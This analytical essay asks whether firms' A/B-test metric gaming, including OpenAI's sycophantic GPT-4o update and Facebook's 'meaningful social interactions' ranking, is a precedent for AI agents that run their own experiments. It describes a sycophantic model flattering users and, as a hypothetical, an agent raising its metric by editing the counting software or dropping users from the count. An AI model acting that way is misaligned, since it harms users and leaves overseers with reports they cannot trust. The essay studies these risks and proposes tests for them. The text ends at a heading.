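# AI agents that run their own experiments, and whether metric gaming by firms is a precedent for them

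## How firms select by A/B testing, and two cases where the metric was gamed

An A/B test is an experiment in which a firm shows a changed version of its product to randomly chosen users, leaves the rest with the current version, and compares the two groups on something it can count, such as purchases or minutes watched. If the count is higher in the group that saw the change, the firm usually keeps it. *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Yahoo, Netflix and Amazon run hundreds of these tests a year. Firms use them on page layouts, chatbots and recommender systems, the software that picks which posts or videos a person sees.

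The metric a firm tracks is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. For example, watch time stands in for enjoyment, and a thumbs-up stands in for a good answer. A change can raise the proxy without improving what it stands for, or while making it worse. This is called metric gaming, and firms have done it to their users without meaning to.

Until recently, people did the thinking in this process. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, now do much of it at some firms, and some revise their own strategies based on the results. The worry is proxy pursuit, in which the agent itself chooses actions that raise its proxy at the expense of the goal. Whether the firms' record of metric gaming is a good precedent for that depends heavily on who did what in the cases that people ran.

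### What an A/B test can measure

Kohavi's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. One group of users, the control, saw ads with the old title layout, and the other, the treatment, saw a new layout. Within hours, revenue from the treatment was high enough to trigger an automatic alert. That usually means there is a bug, such as double billing, but this gain was real. Revenue rose 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Bing repeated the test and got the same result.

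Random assignment makes such a comparison valid. It spreads heavy users, late-night users and people in a bad mood about equally between the two groups, so a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change.

Small gains are hard to distinguish from chance, though. Suppose a video site tries a new ranking on *n* users, keeps *n* others as the control, and compares the two groups' average daily minutes. The standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of the error that chance produces, is about *s*√(2/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of minutes across users. Let *s* be 50 minutes and the true gain 0.3 minutes. With 100,000 users in each group, the standard error is 0.22 minutes, too large to distinguish the gain from chance reliably. With a million in each group, it is 0.07 minutes, and the gain is more than four standard errors. So tests on mature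 products, where gains tend to be small, need many users. Lu and colleagues interviewed six practitioners who routinely ran tests on more than a million users. The practitioners described intense competition inside their firms for users to test on.

Even a very large A/B test measures only certain kinds of effect. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists four reasons someone might quit a social media app and considers which a test would detect. Boring recommendations are easy to detect. So are recommendations that keep people on the app for two hours but leave them feeling bad, since those people open the app less often afterwards. A gradual realization over six months that the app isn't useful is much harder to detect, because firms rarely run a test that long and make many other changes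 in the meantime. Facebook did run one long test, which found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. The fourth reason is disgust at what the app does to other people or to democracy. A test of any length would miss this, because the method assumes that each user's behavior is independent of everyone else's, and a harm to the whole society affects the treatment and control groups alike.

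### Who does each step

A firm that keeps running A/B tests has a selection loop. People set a metric, propose variants, run a trial, and decide what to keep, then start again.

The practitioners in the study by Lu and colleagues divided the work more finely, into seven stages: having the idea, winning over colleagues and managers, designing the experiment, building the feature, launching the test, analyzing the results, and deciding whether to ship. One pass through these stages took from three months to more than a year. People did all of the work, and the team set the success metric at the design stage, before building the feature.

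Choosing the metric takes judgment. *Introduction and Motivation*, the textbook's opening chapter, points out that revenue alone would be a bad metric for a search engine, because filling the site with ads would maximize it. Bing weighs revenue against measures such as sessions per user, which fall if people start to give up on the site. Other firms add guardrail metrics, which a change is not supposed to worsen even if it improves the main metric. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper from Spotify, gives the example of a change meant to increase the minutes of music that people play. The team also tracks podcast minutes, to make sure that the extra music does not simply replace podcasts.

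Software has long handled much of the trial, assigning users and logging what they do. Algorithms called contextual bandits also shift users toward whichever option is scoring better. People still write the options and pick the metric used to score them.

At the last step, many firms follow a decision rule, a standing procedure for choosing which variant to launch based on test results. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a common rule, which is to launch the variant that does best on a proxy that correlates with the outcome the firm wants and is easier to measure in a short test. In practice, according to the Spotify paper, the reasoning behind launch decisions is seldom transparent and often varies from team to team. One benefit of such loose rules is that a person can still look at a winning variant and reject it.

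The experimenter is whoever or whatever runs the selection loop, and the optimized model is the system whose behavior the loop changes. When people run the loop, the two are separate. In a partial merger, an agent runs the loop on some other model. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at YouTube. In a full merger, an agent runs the loop on its own strategy, instructions or code, so the experimenter and the optimized model are the same system.

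| Step | People run the loop | Partial merger | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the metric | People | Usually people | Usually people |
| Propose variants | People | Agent | Agent |
| Run the trial | People, with software | Agent | Agent |
| Decide what to keep | People | Agent, often with human review | Agent, with or without human review |
| What the loop changes | A separate product or model | A separate model | The agent itself |

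The top row matters because people can keep control of the metric while an agent takes over nearly everything else. In the *AutoLR* (2026) recommender system, for example, engineers set the score that guides the agent's search. In the *AgentX* (2026) recommender system, an agent judges each test but refers guardrail breaches to people.

### Two levels of optimization

In a recommender system there is a second optimizer underneath the A/B test, namely the training of the model. Wang and colleagues write the two levels down like this. A ranking model has weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. It also has a configuration Φ, which covers what somebody must settle before training starts: the architecture, the training algorithm and the reward, meaning the recipe that combines clicks, watch time and other signals into one score. Training on logged data D finds the weights with the lowest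 loss, or error, on that recipe:

θ\*(Φ) = the θ that minimizes L(D; θ, Φ)

The upper level picks the configuration:

Φ\* = the Φ that maximizes M(θ\*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

Here M is the north-star metric, the top-level measure by which the firm judges a change in live use, and the condition on G stands for limits such as the cost of training. The firm can't calculate M from old logs, so it has to test the trained model on users and wait days or weeks for a noisy measurement. The upper level therefore relies on A/B tests, and human researchers traditionally did that work.

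Wang and colleagues warn that a model may keep improving on a badly designed reward while users grow less satisfied. Firms run live tests partly to catch this. YouTube had a similar problem before 2012, when it ranked videos by how likely people were to click. Narayanan recalls that clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous, and YouTube moved to expected watch time.

But M is also a proxy. The firm can count it, and it is closer to users' good than the training reward is, but it isn't the same thing. The A/B test should expose the problem if the reward is wrong and M is right, but a bad model will pass if both are wrong in the same direction.

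### GPT-4o, April 2025

Something close to that happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

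The problem began at the lower level. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. People choose the signals and how much each one counts. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also had several other changes ready, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

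*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI selected among trained versions of GPT-4o. Engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes, narrowed them to a handful by their scores on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT.

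In its second account, OpenAI says that in an A/B test it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Training had pushed the model toward answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-ups. The test was poorly suited to detecting excessive flattery, since people who enjoy flattery will reward it both in training and in the test.

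The sources differ somewhat on how much the people who made the decision knew. OpenAI writes that its expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before launch, did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some worried about a change in tone and style and some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the warning is much more specific in the newspaper's account than in the company's.

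OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although work on one was under way and its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI therefore had only a few experts' impressions to weigh against the favorable metrics. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model," and it now calls that the wrong decision.

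Users complained immediately, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI also promised to treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

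The people in the trial liked HH, so the metric was not simply wrong about users' preferences. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, and perhaps most people would have gone on liking it. The objection to a flattering chatbot is that people can like it and still be worse off, and neither a thumbs-up nor a return visit shows whether they are. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but HH was live for only a few days and cannot explain most of them. The version that replaced it, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

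OpenAI did not abandon the metric. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which some users found cold. By October it had set a goal, in a memo to staff, of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later set February 13, 2026 as the date to retire GPT-4o altogether, despite protests from users who were attached to it.

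### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions," 2018 to 2020

OpenAI staff acted after a weekend of bad news, while Facebook staff kept receiving bad news for more than two years.

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the list of posts each user sees. Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. Posts from friends and family would take precedence over posts from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

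*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on a large set of internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was also meant to reverse this decline. It gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text, with multipliers for how close the people were to each other.

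Narayanan pieced together how these points entered the ranking. For each user and post, in simplified form:

score = closeness × Σ (points for an action × predicted probability of that action)

This line shows both levels, with a trained model supplying the probabilities and people supplying the points. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, describes the same general design, in which several models' predictions go into one score. It adds that the company surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful.

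A made-up example shows how much the points matter. Two equally close friends each post something. A holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a serious comment, so it scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5. A political provocation has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a serious comment, so it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.25. The photo is far more likely to get some response, but the provocation ranks higher because a serious comment earns 30 times as many points as a like. This can happen even if the model's predictions are perfectly accurate.

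The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as predicted, but comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, however, many users said that their feeds had got worse. In the fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts were spreading while other material struggled, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint in a memo and concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder.

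Outsiders had meanwhile worked out what the formula rewarded. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%, explicitly because of the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. The researchers wrote that these parties claimed to try to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works."

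Staff proposed fixes, with mixed success. One concerned the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on internal documents, says that Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. A staff member warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook cut the value to four likes in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that angry reactions were disproportionately common on misinformation and toxic posts. That July, staff circulated a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to one like or zero, but its worldwide expansion was stopped at the last minute. The idea came up again later that year and failed. Facebook finally reduced all reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, then cut the angry one to zero that September.

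Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they were just as active on Facebook as before. The people who hesitated had been protecting the metric, but in this case it did not fall.

The second fix concerned "downstream MSI," a part of the ranking that raised posts that seemed likely to collect comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests indicated that weakening it for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. That April she briefed Zuckerberg, the chief executive, on the metric's effects and her proposal. She wrote in a memo afterward that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

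He may have been right that there was a trade-off. When Facebook later trained a model to recognize posts that users judged "bad for the world" and push them down, the first version worked, but people opened the app less often. The company deployed a weaker version, as Narayanan recounts. Narayanan also suspects that one of the repairs went wrong. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares from as much as 30 to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high, and posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments. Nobody outside the company can check this without later documents.

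In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, said it was plainly false that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research. He accused the newspaper of quoting selectively from the leaked documents and argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweighed their benefits. That is a fair caution about leaked memos in general, and no company could adopt every idea its researchers have. But Clegg did not address the specific decisions about MSI, and the evidence for the decision on downstream MSI is a manager's note of what Zuckerberg told her, which is stronger than office gossip. James Barnes, a former employee, gave a milder explanation for the original mistake, saying the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. This is plausible for January 2018 but much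 less so for April 2020.

In both cases, people chose the metric and kept the winning variant. Staff at OpenAI made thumbs-ups into a reward and treated daily return as a sign of success, and the company launched HH despite its testers' doubts. At Facebook, people set a comment at 30 points, and Zuckerberg would not give up MSI to repair the damage. GPT-4o had no part in deciding which version went live. Facebook's ranking models supplied probabilities to a formula that engineers had written, but had no part in deciding what the formula should reward or whether to keep it. As precedents, the cases show that a selection loop can produce a flattering chatbot or an angrier feed without the optimized model choosing anything. If anyone knowingly pursued a proxy, it was the executives who protected a metric after hearing the warnings and the party strategists who had learned what it rewarded.

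## Arguments that the merger makes the precedent stronger or weaker

### Two claims that the record might support

The firms' record could support either of two claims about AI agents. The gaming claim is that a selection loop that keeps whatever scores best on a proxy tends to produce metric gaming, whoever runs it. The aim claim is that an agent in such a loop will aim at the proxy and choose harmful actions because they raise the score. The gaming claim can be true while the aim claim is false. For example, Facebook's feed became angrier even though its ranking models weren't aiming at anger.

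*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction, using a bottle cap as its example. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because somebody searched through possible designs and picked one that worked, not because the cap is trying to. The paper therefore separates a system's purpose, which is what someone optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. To count as an optimizer in the paper's sense, a system must search internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents. GPT-4o's purpose in April 2025 included earning thumbs-ups. OpenAI's choice of which version to launch doesn't show whether earning them was also a goal of the model, because that depends on its internal workings.

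Even if a system has a goal, it may not be the goal used to select it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze where every door is red. It may learn to head for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until the doors are blue. Similarly, an agent that a firm selects for raising watch time might aim for watch time, people's enjoyment, or long videos. An agent with any of these aims could score well in the trials. The claim about what an agent aims for therefore needs its own evidence, drawn from what agents do when the proxy and the goal require different actions.

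When would selection produce a system that searches for itself, and not just another bottle cap? Hubinger and colleagues give a rough model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the set of options in half. Training has *P* bits to spend. Building a system that can do *x* bits of its own searching costs *f*(*x*), and training spreads the rest over *N* kinds of situation that each need a different solution. Each situation then gets

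(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and training favors the *x* that makes this largest. Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With two kinds of situation, the best *x* is 1, and training does nearly all the work. With 40 kinds, the best *x* is 20. Training then contributes only 15 bits to each situation, and the system's own search contributes 20.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It still gives some reason to expect more internal search in a language agent than in a ranking model, because a ranking model does one narrow job, while a firm might ask an agent to improve almost anything it can count. Memory also favors internal search, since a system that saves its results can search for longer. In 2019 they called a network that stored what it learned from one episode to the next completely hypothetical, but an agent that keeps a log of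 its past trials now does a version of this.

### What each system would do if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that doesn't require looking inside the system. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test because it would sit there just the same in a wider pipe.

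Their simplest example of a system that passes is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start going left.

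Whether a system passes the test depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it fails. But the thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known how the heater would be wired.

A fixed ranking model is like the thermostat. Suppose angry posts began to drive people off Facebook instead of drawing comments. The fixed model would still predict comments, and the formula would still rank those posts near the top. Retraining on new logs would correct the predictions, so the model and its training process together pass the test.

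This matters even for a design meant to prevent manipulation. Earlier researchers had proposed scoring a recommender on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of on real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that firms usually build such user models from past clicks. If recommended posts began to shift people's opinions in a new way, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommendations. By their test, the recommender and its training process, taken together, influence opinions in a goal-directed way.

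A firm that runs A/B tests also meets this criterion, because its choice of what to launch depends on the results. If flattery had made people leave ChatGPT, fewer would have come back during the trial, and OpenAI would presumably have launched a different version. The version it launched had fixed weights, so it would have kept flattering people until someone replaced it.

A self-experimenting agent can adapt without help from its makers. When a tactic stops raising the metric, the agent detects this in its next trial and drops the tactic, so no engineer has to retrain it. The clearest change that a full merger brings is that the agent now has this ability, which previously only the firm had.

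Kenton and colleagues also have a way to find out what an agent is adapting for, which is to cut a variable off from its consequences and see whether the system still responds to it. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position had no effect on getting cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. Similarly, a firm would sooner or later stop chasing daily use if it no longer brought in money, so daily use is a means for the firm. To test an agent whose job is to raise daily use, one could break the link between daily use and users' good, make sure the agent knows, and watch what it does. If the agent stops or objects, it was treating daily use as a means. If it carries on, it may be aiming at daily use itself, or it may only be following instructions. To rule out the second explanation, the firm would also have to make clear that it wants what is good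 for users.

The test can't separate agents that share an objective. If a human and a helpful robot have the same payoff, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would also treat a firm and an AI agent as one if both wanted more daily use. The result also depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the model leaves out profit, daily use will look like the firm's final goal. An experiment with no measure of users' good could make almost any agent look as if it pursues proxies.

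### Arguments that the precedent is stronger

The most direct argument goes like this:

1. At OpenAI and Facebook, selection on a proxy produced metric gaming although the optimized model didn't want anything.
2. A self-experimenting agent contains the same selection.
3. So it will tend to produce metric gaming too, whatever it wants.

Paleka (2025), in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, applies part of this argument to chatbots. Paleka compares an A/B test to REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning. If the only rewards are 1 and 0, REINFORCE changes the model's weights after a success and leaves them unchanged after a failure. Similarly, a firm running an A/B test prepares an update and rolls it out only if users stay.

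The extension to agents is a reconstruction, but it can draw on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). RAAPs are processes, such as wars and economies, that run in much the same way whichever agents carry out the parts. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who commented on the essay, writes that in such cases roles like producer and consumer explain more than the particular agents who fill them. If metric gaming is a process of this kind, it shouldn't matter much that an agent now fills the role of experimenter.

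The comparison with REINFORCE is weaker than it looks, though, because in REINFORCE the reward shapes the update, whereas an A/B test only accepts or rejects an update that somebody made for other reasons. Each decision supplies at most one bit of selection. The loop can therefore keep only the kinds of gaming that the variants already contain, so the proposer matters. A careful agent might offer fewer harmful variants than a team of hurried engineers, or many more. To find out, a firm could run the same loop on the same metric with several models as proposers. Critch's picture is right if they all drift toward similar gaming, and wrong if the amount of gaming varies greatly with the model. This is the best argument for a stronger precedent, but it supports only the claim about gaming, because it applies whatever the agent's goals are and so gives no evidence about them.

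Another argument is that people slow a selection loop down because they get tired, have doubts, worry about lawsuits and have to persuade colleagues. An agent has few of these troubles, so the same selection will run faster and with fewer objections. The part about doubt and liability is a reconstruction, but the essayist Gwern makes the economic part in detail in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step took. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed, so firms have a reason to remove the overseer. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down, "but the pressure will always be there."

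Amdahl's law also limits how much the agent can speed up the loop. Suppose one pass takes 90 days, 60 for people's work and 30 for the trial on users. Taking the people out makes the loop at most three times as fast, because the trial still takes 30 days. A firm could go further by asking a language model to predict what users would do, but the agent would then be optimizing an estimate of a metric that is itself a proxy. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026) examines such predictions on an archive of thousands of tests by the website Upworthy. Predictions calibrated against human data recovered the true effect, but only with certain methods. Those methods rely on assumptions that can't be checked for a new change and that become less plausible the more it differs from past ones.

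Human doubt didn't stop the launch of GPT-4o. People had more effect afterwards, when they withdrew it. The useful comparison is therefore how long it takes to get from first warning to withdrawal when people run the loop and when agents run it. Liability also remains, since anyone who sues will sue the firm.

Agents might also game metrics through long plans. A/B tests mostly last days or weeks, so they select for quick effects. An agent that works for months could do something that raises its metric much later, such as gradually making users dependent on it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supplies one premise of this argument, that longer tasks require more initiative from the AI. It cites measurements by METR, a research organization, in which the length of the tasks AIs can complete has grown exponentially. The rest of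 the argument is a reconstruction.

Longer horizons could just as well reduce gaming. An agent that cared about next year's engagement would avoid the extra notifications that backfired in Facebook's long trial. Patience helps only when the harm drives people away, not when it keeps them coming back. Good evidence of a longer horizon would be an agent that gives up some of its score now for a larger gain later, when no earlier trial had rewarded doing so. Neither GPT-4o nor Facebook's ranking models did this, so if agents do, longer horizons are a reason to worry about them but also make the firms' record a worse guide to them.

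The same is true of the argument from measurement, which is also a reconstruction. A metric is a number that software computes. An agent that can edit code may be able to edit that software, or choose which users it counts, and so raise the number without changing anything for users. Suppose 100 accounts watch an average of 30 minutes of video in a day, and ten of them watch nothing. An agent that reclassifies those ten as bots and drops them raises the average to 33.3 minutes, while total viewing stays at 3,000 minutes.

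It would be sensible for a firm to keep the counting software out of the agent's reach, but the boundary is hard to draw because removing real bots from the count is a legitimate improvement that the firm may want from its agent. The firm could also have a separate team compute the metric from raw logs. If the gap between the team's figure and the counting software's figure widened as the agent worked, that would be good evidence of tampering. The variants in the two documented cases had no access to the counters, so those cases can't be used to predict what agents with access would do.

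### Arguments that the precedent is weaker

One reason to discount the record is that the firms had a financial motive. People at OpenAI and Facebook chose metrics that tracked growth, and Facebook's leaders defended theirs after hearing about the damage. An agent doesn't own shares or report to investors, so it may lack the motive that caused the documented harm. This argument is a reconstruction, although Drexler takes a related view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects competition between developers to favor advice that appeals to people over advice that is good for them, and thinks the leading concern will be people who use AI to deceive for profit and power.

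But the agent gets its metric from the same firm. If the firm wants growth, the agent will work for growth whether or not it cares about money. Commercial motives also explain why OpenAI tracked daily return and why Facebook kept "meaningful social interactions," but they don't fully explain the flattering model or the angry feed, which nobody at either company set out to make. Those resulted from repeatedly selecting whatever raised the metrics. A nonprofit that gave an agent an engagement metric would be a fairly clean test, because gaming there would show that the profit motive isn't necessary. It would also be informative if an agent with clear evidence of harm recommended a change that lowered its own metric, which Zuckerberg declined to do.

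A more hopeful argument is that a language model can understand the real goal. Facebook's ranking models estimated the chance of a comment but did not represent a user's well-being. A language model can explain why a lonely person might enjoy flattery and be worse off for it, so it could notice that a winning variant is harmful and refuse to keep it. Drexler similarly proposes models that predict human approval and disapproval, which would flag a plan's bad side effects for the people overseeing it.

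Understanding a goal isn't the same as having it, however. GPT-4o, also a language model, could probably have written a decent essay on the dangers of flattery, yet it flattered people anyway. Facebook's executives certainly understood what well-being was. The argument still shows that an agent *could* do better than a ranking model, which had no chance at all. To test whether it does, one could show an agent a winning variant and strong evidence that the variant hurts users, without letting the agent's decision affect its score. If the agent keeps the variant, it isn't using what it knows. If it rejects the variant, one could repeat the trial with the score at stake.

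The next argument is that trying things out and planning are different processes. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. In selection, a process tries an option, gets a score, and tries another, and only the final choice matters. In control, the system gets a single path through the world and every step counts, as with a heat-seeking missile. *Control vs Selection*, a later post on the same idea, compares finding the target by selection to having a device that could teleport you anywhere and back, so you could go and look.

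This suggests an argument against the precedent, though Demski doesn't make it. The firms were selecting among variants that nobody had proposed in order to exploit users, whereas a planning agent chooses an action because of the effects it predicts. The agent might foresee the harm and avoid it, or foresee the gain and deliberately pursue it. The firms' process arrived at flattery by accident, so it is poor evidence about either possibility.

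Demski's own examples make the contrast less sharp. A chess program plays one real game, which is control, but picks each move by searching through many possible games, which is selection. A search can also contain control, because a good search process has to decide what to try next. Demski notes that when each trial uses a lot of resources, it may be worth planning the ones that will reveal the most. This is close to what a self-experimenting agent does. A/B testing also involves some control, because its trials affect real people, who get the bad variants as well as the good ones. Demski counts bandit problems, in which an algorithm keeps choosing among options of unknown value, as control for the same reason.

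The European parties, rather than the firm, are a human precedent for the planning version. They learned what Facebook's ranking rewarded and changed their posts to suit it, so they were revising their strategy from results. They resemble a self-experimenting agent more than the ranking model does, and they knew the attacks were bad. Their case is some evidence for the aim claim, at least for experimenters who badly want to win. Reading an agent's first proposals, before there are any trial results, could help distinguish planning from selection. If the agent suggests flattery in the first round because it will bring people back, it is planning. If flattery appears only after many rounds, and the agent doesn't give that reason, it more likely comes from selection.

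Finally, one could argue that the firm is still the optimizer because it sets the metric and can stop the loop whenever it likes, so gaming by its agent is just gaming by the firm with better tools. Drexler supports the premise that the firm keeps control. He argues that trading or missile defense may require machine speed, but strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and an AI that could make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority. The conclusion about metric gaming is this report's reconstruction.

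Control of the metric is valuable, as another of Drexler's examples shows. In it, an AI adviser gives advice that is worth 10 to a client who follows it and nothing to one who doesn't. An honest presentation persuades half the clients, and an exaggerated one persuades 90%. If the firm scores the adviser on average results across all clients, an honest adviser scores 5 and an exaggerating one scores 9. If the firm counts only clients who accept the advice, both score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. A firm can therefore remove an incentive to manipulate by changing what it counts. But it may not want to, because an adviser that exaggerates has more customers.

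The argument's weak point is its assumption that there is only one optimizer. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a firm and its agent can both be optimizers, because both can adapt to changes in the world. The power to stop a loop also matters only if people use it. Gwern describes overseers who lose the skill to check a machine's choices and end up approving whatever it proposes. In chess, people who partnered with programs once improved the programs' play, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes. A firm could test whether its agent has an aim of its own by changing the metric partway through. An agent that drops its old tactics at once is probably serving the firm, while one that keeps working toward the old metric, or argues for bringing it back, has its own aim.

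### Whether there has to be an agent at all

Drexler's more basic objection is that the merger may be unnecessary. Specialized systems can do each of the many tasks in research and development. One system might propose designs, another build them, and another test them, while people describe the task and judge the results. Technology would then improve faster and faster without any single system improving itself. None of the parts would have the job of optimizing its own structure or the state of the world. Drexler adds that selection for efficiency would work against any part that put effort into something other than its task.

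On this view, a firm could automate the whole A/B testing loop without creating an experimenter that has aims. The claim about aims would then not apply, but the claim about gaming still would. Drexler more or less endorses the gaming claim, since he expects advanced AI to find many ways of harming people that the people themselves enjoy.

Gwern's essay argues that market pressure instead favors unified agents, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments learns more from less data. An adaptive trial, in which interim results determine whether to continue, can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial needs. That saving would be valuable to firms whose teams compete for users to test on. But it is weaker support for unified agents than Gwern suggests, because bandit algorithms already choose what to try next, and they are very narrow software. The saving gives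 firms a reason to automate the choice of experiments, but not necessarily to let the same system judge the results and rewrite itself.

Kenton and colleagues' analysis of the actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design, is a bigger problem for Drexler. The actor picks whichever action the critic rates highest, and the critic only tries to predict rewards accurately. A modeler who treats the critic as the only agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues say this is wrong, because the two parts together plainly are. The incentive appears when one models them as two agents with joint influence, or as a single system. By the same reasoning, a service that proposes variants and a separate service that scores them could pursue a proxy together, even if inspecting either one revealed nothing wrong.

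Drexler concedes that some arrangements of components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and that the conditions for avoiding this need more study, but expects developers to learn which arrangements to avoid. Drexler also thinks that stable components are easier to manage than an agent that modifies itself. One way to find the source of metric gaming is to replace a single component, such as the one that scores variants, with another company's model. If the gaming stops, the fault was in that component, and Drexler's modular design has made it easy to find and fix. If the new combination games the metric in the same way, the cause lies in the metric or in how the parts fit together, and splitting up the agent hasn't removed it.

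## What the mathematics of selection predicts when trials multiply

If agents run the same selection loop as people, only faster, gaming may increase because each extra trial gives a bad variant another chance to win. But in the simplest model of selection, the winning variants also get better. Extra trials make things worse for users only under further conditions, which can be stated fairly exactly.

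### The best of many noisy scores

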